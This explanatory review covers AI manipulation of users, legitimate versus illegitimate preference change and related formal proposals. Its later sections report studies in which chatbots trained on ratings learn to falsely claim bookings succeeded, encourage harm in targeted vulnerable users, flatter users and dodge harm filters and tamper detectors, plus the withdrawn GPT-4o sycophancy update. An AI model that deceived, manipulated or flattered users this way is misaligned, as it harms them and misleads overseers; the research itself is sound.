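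Recent work still uses covertness as the main criterion, but what has to be hidden varies. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. Under this definition, an assistant that announced its aim but concealed its technique would not be manipulating the smoker, although its influence would be partly covert in Carroll, Chan and colleagues' sense. To evaluate an interface for exposing manipulation, the paper measures how far users' beliefs shift in conversation. Good advice also shifts beliefs, so this measure can't identify manipulation without a separate judgement about what the assistant was hiding.

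Even when influence is open, it can be hard to say whether it is manipulation. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs give most smokers no new information and work largely through disgust, yet many people would hesitate to call a health campaign that uses them manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use such campaigns to show that influence can bypass rational argument without clearly being manipulation.

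### How the change came about

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by Nora Ammann, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in people's values and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement matters because an assistant can also wrong people by preventing a change, for example by soothing the worries that were about to make a smoker quit.

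Legitimacy here concerns how a change came about, not whether the new values are better. When someone's values change, so does the standard by which they judge the change, so Ammann argues that comparing the old values with the new ones may not show which are better. In her examples, one person suspects there is something valuable in jazz, goes to concerts and gradually comes to love it. Another comes to love jazz through a cult that uses coercive persuasion and drugs. They end up with the same taste, but the first person directed the process and could have stopped at any time. A third person, whose love of jazz comes from a recommender's stream of videos, falls somewhere in between. Ammann proposes self-determination and the ability to change course as a starting point for judging legitimacy, not a complete account.

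The tests give different results for the smoker:

| Version | Incentive to change the smoker | Departure from saying nothing | The four features together | Process the smoker directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open advice | Yes | Yes | Persuasion | Yes |
| Same advice, assistant rewarded for accuracy alone | No | Yes | Persuasion | Yes |
| Hidden steering | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, if bypassing judgement counts as harm | No |
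| Nagging | Yes | Yes | Unclear: open, but unwelcome | No |

Hidden steering is suspect under all four tests, although a designer who counts only damage to health could still excuse it. Comparison with the default does not distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. Nagging most clearly fails the process test, because the smoker has told the assistant to stop.

The process test becomes harder to apply when someone gives up control in advance. Alice asked her assistant to refuse all her later requests for unhealthy food. If it refuses, she has chosen the process but can no longer change course. If it gives in when she asks for fast food, she keeps control in the moment but loses the commitment she chose. Self-determination and the ability to change course usually go together, and Ammann does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

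*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry, which it presents as the only general model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. An assistant following this model would help the smoker examine the habit without deciding in advance that they should quit. Open advice might also fail this standard, because the assistant has a goal for the conversation. Asking questions instead would not be enough, since an assistant rewarded for smoke-free days could choose questions likely to lead the smoker toward quitting.

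*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people lose control to language models in real conversations, turns such ideas into rules for classifying transcripts. The rules do not count a change of values as a distortion if the user reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the resulting values are authentically their own. They also exclude cases where the model helped the user put existing values into words, or where the user regrets an action but not the values behind it. These rules allow people to learn from a model, which a ban on influence would not. However, they rely partly on how the user feels afterwards, so a reader of the transcript would also need to judge how well the user had reflected.

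### Letting people judge changes to their own preferences

Asking the person is the most direct way to find out whether a change is welcome. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two relevant kinds of preference. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes but wishes they didn't has a meta-preference. A preference-change preference concerns the method of change, such as a smoker's willingness to be swayed by medical evidence but not by emotional pressure.

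*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. Respondents sometimes attached conditions to what they wanted from AI, such as that it should never sound human unless asked to. A general question about whether influence is acceptable would miss such conditions.

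To let a dynamic-reward MDP express such preferences, as Carroll and colleagues suggest, its reward functions would also have to score changes in the person. One way to write this is

$$R_\theta(s_t, \theta_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1})$$

where $\theta$ is the self who judges, and $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$ are the person's cognitive states before and after the step.

Some invented numbers show how this could separate Diana from Bob. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Suppose she also wishes she had more energy, and adds $b$ points for every step that leaves her energised. She then prefers the nudge if

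$$-100 + b > 10, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b > 110$$

With $b = 120$, she scores each nudge at 20. Energised Diana already prefers nudges, so the rule that no self may be worse off than under inaction now permits them. Natural Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist, so his scores stay the same and the agent must still leave him alone. The two decision problems now differ because of what Diana and Bob want, rather than the designer's opinion of exercise.

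If $b$ were only 50, tired Diana would score a nudge at −50 and the agent would not nudge her. This fits Franklin and colleagues' warning that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

The designer still has to find out what $b$ is. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a social media company could ask people how much time they want to spend on its platform next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. But the company may lose money by respecting the answers, and it may be unethical to respect some meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin compare a request for consent with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender that gave a similar warning would have to predict the film's effect on the viewer, which film classifiers don't attempt.

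The proposal also leads to a regress. A system can change a person's meta-preferences, and judging whether that change was welcome requires a preference about meta-preferences, which a system could change too. Ashton and Franklin allow arbitrarily many such levels, but judging a change at any level requires another level above it.

Franklin and colleagues argue that a designer can't stop the regress by asking what the person would want with full information and time for calm reflection, because these conditions already express meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so what they want after calm reflection might not represent them better.

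The extended reward function avoids an endless list of levels because $\theta$ can include a person's views about every kind of change, including changes to those views. But the person before a change and the person after it can still disagree. Suppose an agent persuades Bob that an open-minded person should try out every belief, and Bob then welcomes the conspiracy theories. The original Bob may object to both steps even though the new Bob approves of them. The designer again has to decide which Bob has authority, or give each a veto, as ParetoUD does.

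### What constructive alignment adds

Kanwal and Tran propose constructive alignment, in which a system estimates a person's well-being over a whole course of events and tries to improve it, using only policies that meet certain constraints. They call these constraints meta-preferences. The term may be confusing, because Kanwal and Tran choose the constraints on general grounds, while Franklin and colleagues' meta-preferences belong to the individual.

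The model separates a person's preferences $\theta_t$ from their beliefs $b_t$. It also separates the system's action from how the system presents information, which designers and institutions control. It divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette, plan to save money, think of themselves as a rebel and value their health, all at the same time.

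| Constraint | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between the layers stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | Judged by the person's final preferences, dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far from where a baseline policy would have led |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences don't increase on average |
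| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it preserves their future options |

The epistemic integrity constraint can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the original decision problem could not, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. It can also rule out misleading truths. If the assistant told the smoker only about people who died young, every story could be true and still make the smoker's estimate of the risk less accurate. Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint to factual errors but not to moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is uncertain.

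The constraint helps less with Alice. Her assistant could soothe her worries about unhealthy food without telling her anything false, so that she still knew the risks but cared less about them. Her cravings and values would then conflict less, which improves inner coherence, and her final self would be content, which satisfies reflective endorsement. Of the constraints with a formula, only bounded influence might still stop the assistant, depending on its baseline and limits.

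For each time $t$, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

They limit both the sum of these distances over time and the distance at each step, to restrict how fast preferences change. As written, however, the second limit only caps how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment and doesn't restrict how quickly they got there.

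Suppose the smoker's desire to smoke would stay at 8 on a scale of 10 without the assistant. Open advice cuts it to 2 on the first day, and it stays there for 60 days. The daily distances from 8 add up to 6 × 60 = 360. Hidden steering lowers the desire by 0.1 a day and also reaches 2 on day 60, but its distances add up to only 183. The largest distance is 6 in both cases, so both meet or both break the cap. A total limit of 200 would permit hidden steering and forbid open advice, and a limit on the daily change would also favour hidden steering. These constraints measure the size of an influence, but the objection to hidden steering is that the smoker never agreed to it.

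The constraint can also miss influence because it takes averages before measuring the distance. If an agent is equally likely to make someone much more or much less attached to a habit, the person's expected preference may not change. The constraint would then register no influence, even though the agent is certain to change the person.

Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch and do not test it. They leave open how to measure conflict and distance, how strict the limits should be and which baseline to use. They also accept that the constraints are not uniquely correct, and that alignment remains "underdetermined without further normative commitments" about which changes are improvements. Apart from the condition on factual error, what counts as legitimate under the proposal depends mostly on these choices.

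The choice of baseline is especially hard to avoid in the smoker's case. Kanwal and Tran think a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation, but not for cases such as addiction, where a system may need to intervene to preserve a person's agency. The assistant's designer would therefore have to decide whether this person's smoking is an addiction to overcome or a preference to respect before limiting the assistant's influence.

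## What trained systems do when feedback can be influenced

To find out whether trained systems act on an incentive to change people, we need separate evidence that they can influence people, that training rewards them for it, and that they plan it, choosing what to say because of its effect on later feedback. A system can persuade people because somebody told it to, even if its training never rewarded persuasion. Training can also reinforce a manipulative reply that the system first produced by chance, without the system planning anything.

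### Persuasion on request

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI systems' capacity to persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

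| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims people heard had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

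In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a system that learns from ratings, because users usually rate a conversation at its end, when the effect is strongest.

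The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI systems were told to persuade. The experiments therefore show what such systems can do, but not whether training on people's feedback would lead them to try to persuade people without being told to.

### Recommenders that shift their users' tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied training that rewards engagement when users' tastes can change. They gave each simulated user a taste represented as a direction, measured in degrees. Users engage more with items close to that direction, and their tastes gradually shift towards ones the feed seems likely to satisfy. The researchers made users more predictable when their tastes lay in certain directions, so a recommender could get more reward by shifting tastes towards those directions.

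One recommender maximised engagement one step at a time. A second used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement over the whole run. A third used reinforcement learning too, but its objective also included how well its items suited the user's initial taste and the taste the user would have developed with a random feed. The table shows how each recommender's items scored on engagement and on fit with each of those two tastes, averaged over 1,000 runs.

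| Recommender | By the user's taste at the time | By the user's initial taste | By the taste a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows real-time reward. As the theory predicts for that objective, the long-term recommender scored highest when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but its scores were negative by the other two standards. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, even though its objective did not include later engagement.

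The last column is a counterfactual reward, with a random feed as the default policy. The study therefore tests that idea in a larger setting than the career gridworld, but only partially, because the third recommender mixed the counterfactual reward with the other two. Its total over the three columns was 16.05, compared with 6.33 for the long-term recommender. It was trained to maximise that total, so the result shows that the training worked, but not that users would want the outcome. In the simulation, the random feed itself made users' tastes drift in the opposite direction.

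Outside a simulation, nobody can directly observe users' tastes or how a random feed would have changed them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict tastes from 7,500 records of what users saw and chose, then trained recommenders on users simulated by the network. When they tested the recommenders on the original users, the one with all three standards scored 15.52 in total, and the one trained only for engagement scored 3.36.

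The network was less reliable at evaluating recommenders. It estimated that the long-term recommender in the table would score 2.05 by the random-feed standard, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a designer who looked only at the estimate would have thought this one served its users acceptably. Any agent that maximises a counterfactual reward depends on such a prediction.

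The researchers built the simulation so that changing users would increase the reward, and they gave the network the correct rule for how users choose. Their results show that an ordinary learning algorithm will find such an opportunity, but not how often one arises in real feeds. A "preference" in this model is also whatever drives the next click, which is narrower than what most people mean by the word.

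### Language models trained on their users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on a chatbot. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method that makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely. They repeated this over several rounds of conversations in four settings.

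- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
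- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In the booking setting, users misjudged the result because they saw only part of what happened, as with Lang and colleagues' software log. The advice setting is the closest to final reward, because the advice has changed the person who later gives the rating.

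Not every user would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such ratings. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in this small group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still target them when their backgrounds did not mention gullibility, as long as something else set them apart. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were the same as before training.

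### Fixes that moved the problem

One attempted fix was to mix ordinary safety data into the training data. Even when safety data made up 75% of the mix, the model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

Williams and colleagues also had a second language model read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best. With a filter in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, a behavior the filter was less likely to catch. Training against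 Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector had a similar effect.

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made them reward bad replies. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which optimised language models for simulated audiences, points out that real users have outside knowledge and may punish a model for making things up. That should help with a false booking, which the traveller will eventually discover, but it is less likely to help with advice that a user is glad to hear. The 2% result also means the danger doesn't depend on how most people rate.

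### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A change of this kind reached ChatGPT users in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

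The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that such ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

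Before the release, the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because the company was judging the training by users' immediate approval, which had also been part of the training reward.

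Unlike the simulations, this case involved a large commercial system and real people. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI's account does not compare the update with a version trained without the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Training on signals from real users can also fail without influencing anybody. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen versions of a social chatbot, which its developers trained with learned reward models and then compared by how much people used them. The reward model based on user traffic rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but the one based on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In a trial with real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned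 to score well on a reward model rather than to please users, and the developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement, their final measure of success, rose in most of the released versions, but it doesn't show whether users were glad to be spending more time with a chatbot.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Most studies of sycophancy concern bias that raters already have. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a two-stage mechanism. If people's ratings slightly favour replies that accept their premises, a reward model can learn to reward agreement, and optimising against that model can then amplify the bias.

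Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose raters prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices with the Boltzmann formula gives the agreeable answer an advantage of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Standard training maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy is then

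$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the learned reward for answer $y$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 7.4. A model that gave this answer 30% of the time before training would give it 76% of the time afterwards. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it would do so 96% of the time. Nobody's preferences have to change for this to happen, because the model is exploiting a bias that was there from the start.

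There is evidence for each stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. In another study it reviews, eleven models judged moral conflicts and, in 48% of cases, told the user they were right whichever side the user took. A third found that a simple statement of opinion reliably made models sycophantic, while a claim of expertise hardly mattered. This makes their agreement hard to defend as sensible deference, because an agent that treated the user's opinion as evidence should give more weight to an expert's.

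However, a model can become sycophantic without being trained on biased ratings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a student model trained to prefer another model's replies. The student picked up the other model's habit of giving in when users push back, although an audit found no overt example of this in the data and only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A model's sycophancy therefore doesn't by itself show that its own training rewarded sycophancy.

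### What happens over longer conversations

The benchmark SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives up its position under repeated pressure and how often it changes sides. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that in tests on 17 models, alignment training made them give way more, while larger size and training in reasoning made them more resistant.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) is less reassuring about capable models. It compares systems that plan, use tools and reconsider their work in response to feedback with the same models answering once. The extra rounds increased sycophancy, and more capable models sometimes drifted further, which the paper attributes to their greater ability to track what the user prefers. This finding and the more reassuring one may both be right, since a model can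 resist open pressure well and still adjust to a user over many small revisions.

Records of real use show that people take an active part in this. *Who's in Charge?* analysed summaries of 7,200 conversations in which an assistant might have seriously distorted a user's view of reality. The assistant most often did this by validating what the user already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. Users asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it, so most of these conversations escalated. In one group of conversations, the assistant confirmed users' suspicions of surveillance over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and the users developed those suspicions into elaborate accounts of persecution.

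By contrast, most conversations about moral questions did not escalate, although users repeatedly asked whether they or somebody else had acted wrongly and accepted the verdict. The study selected conversations that looked risky and used language models to help classify them. It shows a pattern of mutual reinforcement, but not whether training on user feedback caused it.

### Asking for the rating after the outcome

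A system can earn good ratings by making users too optimistic if they rate its advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS* (short for "Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later ratings would remove this incentive. In their main setting, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution.

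Liang and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of rating as a difference in whose beliefs about the world, $s$, they depend on:

$$\text{immediate: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U(s)]$$

$U(s)$ is how well the customer can be expected to fare if the world is in state $s$. $b^H$ is what the customer believes after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise an immediate rating by changing this belief. $P^W$ belongs to a separate model that simulates the outcome of the purchase. The designers can keep the conversation out of that model's input so that the chatbot can't influence it. The simulated outcome may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't gain by making it wrong.

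During training, a large language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. When the customer rated the chatbot immediately, ratings rose but the value of the purchases fell, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the customer saw the outcome before rating, both ratings and purchase value rose. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots.

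| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how a chatbot with a fault like the GPT-4o update's can pass a user trial. People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

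In the experiments with MONA, by contrast, approval based on outcomes brought reward hacking back, probably because the agent's wording in the loan task influenced the outcome on which its rating depended. The chatbot in the shop can affect what the customer buys, but not whether that television has 8K resolution.

Hindsight also helps here because the customer wants the same thing before and after the purchase. Like direct learning, the method assumes fixed preferences, and it gives the customer better evidence about whether the product satisfies them. If the advice changes what people want, a later rating can make things worse, as it did in Williams and colleagues' advice setting. Bob, too, would rate the conspiracy theories highly in hindsight.

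People can also keep a false belief after acting on it has harmed them. *Who's in Charge?* found about 50 cases in which users appeared to have adopted a distorted view of reality. Many had acted on it, and some had lost money or damaged relationships as a result. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In a similar number of cases, users had sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write, and these users often regretted it immediately. Users rating the assistant in hindsight would have penalised it for the messages but probably not for the beliefs.

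The shop experiment is a favourable case because each customer had one clear requirement and learned at once whether the product met it. Liang and colleagues accept that advice with complicated, long-term consequences will need more elaborate simulations. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction faces the same difficulty, since a user may be satisfied months later because the advice was good or because the user has changed.

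### Whether the systems plan their influence

The long-term recommender comes closest to using influence as a means to later reward. It shifted users' tastes more than the one-step recommender did, and the main difference between them was that its training counted future engagement. But the planning may have happened only in the training algorithm, which reinforced choices that led to high total engagement. The trained recommender could be following a fixed rule about which items to show to which users.

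The chatbot in the therapy setting needed even less foresight, because each conversation had only one reply and one rating. Training could have linked signs of gullibility with encouragement. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where planning would have been more useful. Training was unstable, and the model did not become noticeably more harmful than with one or two steps.

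To look for intent, the researchers took a model trained on a set of users of whom 10% were vulnerable, and asked it to write out its reasoning before replying. They gave it the same user twice, changing only the user's character traits. When the user was vulnerable, the model often reasoned that it should manipulate or deceive them, almost always supposedly for their own good. Explicitly harmful motives were rare. The model had not written out any reasoning during training, yet its reasoning justified whatever the training had rewarded, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning".

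The researchers do not treat the model's written reasoning as proof of a plan, because such reasoning may not reflect what produces a language model's answer. The model could have acquired a habit of encouraging certain users and then composed a reason for it when asked. The check that Carroll, Chan and colleagues proposed would help to distinguish a plan from a habit. The researchers could tell the model, without further training, that a vulnerable user has begun to give bad ratings for encouragement, and see whether it changes its approach.
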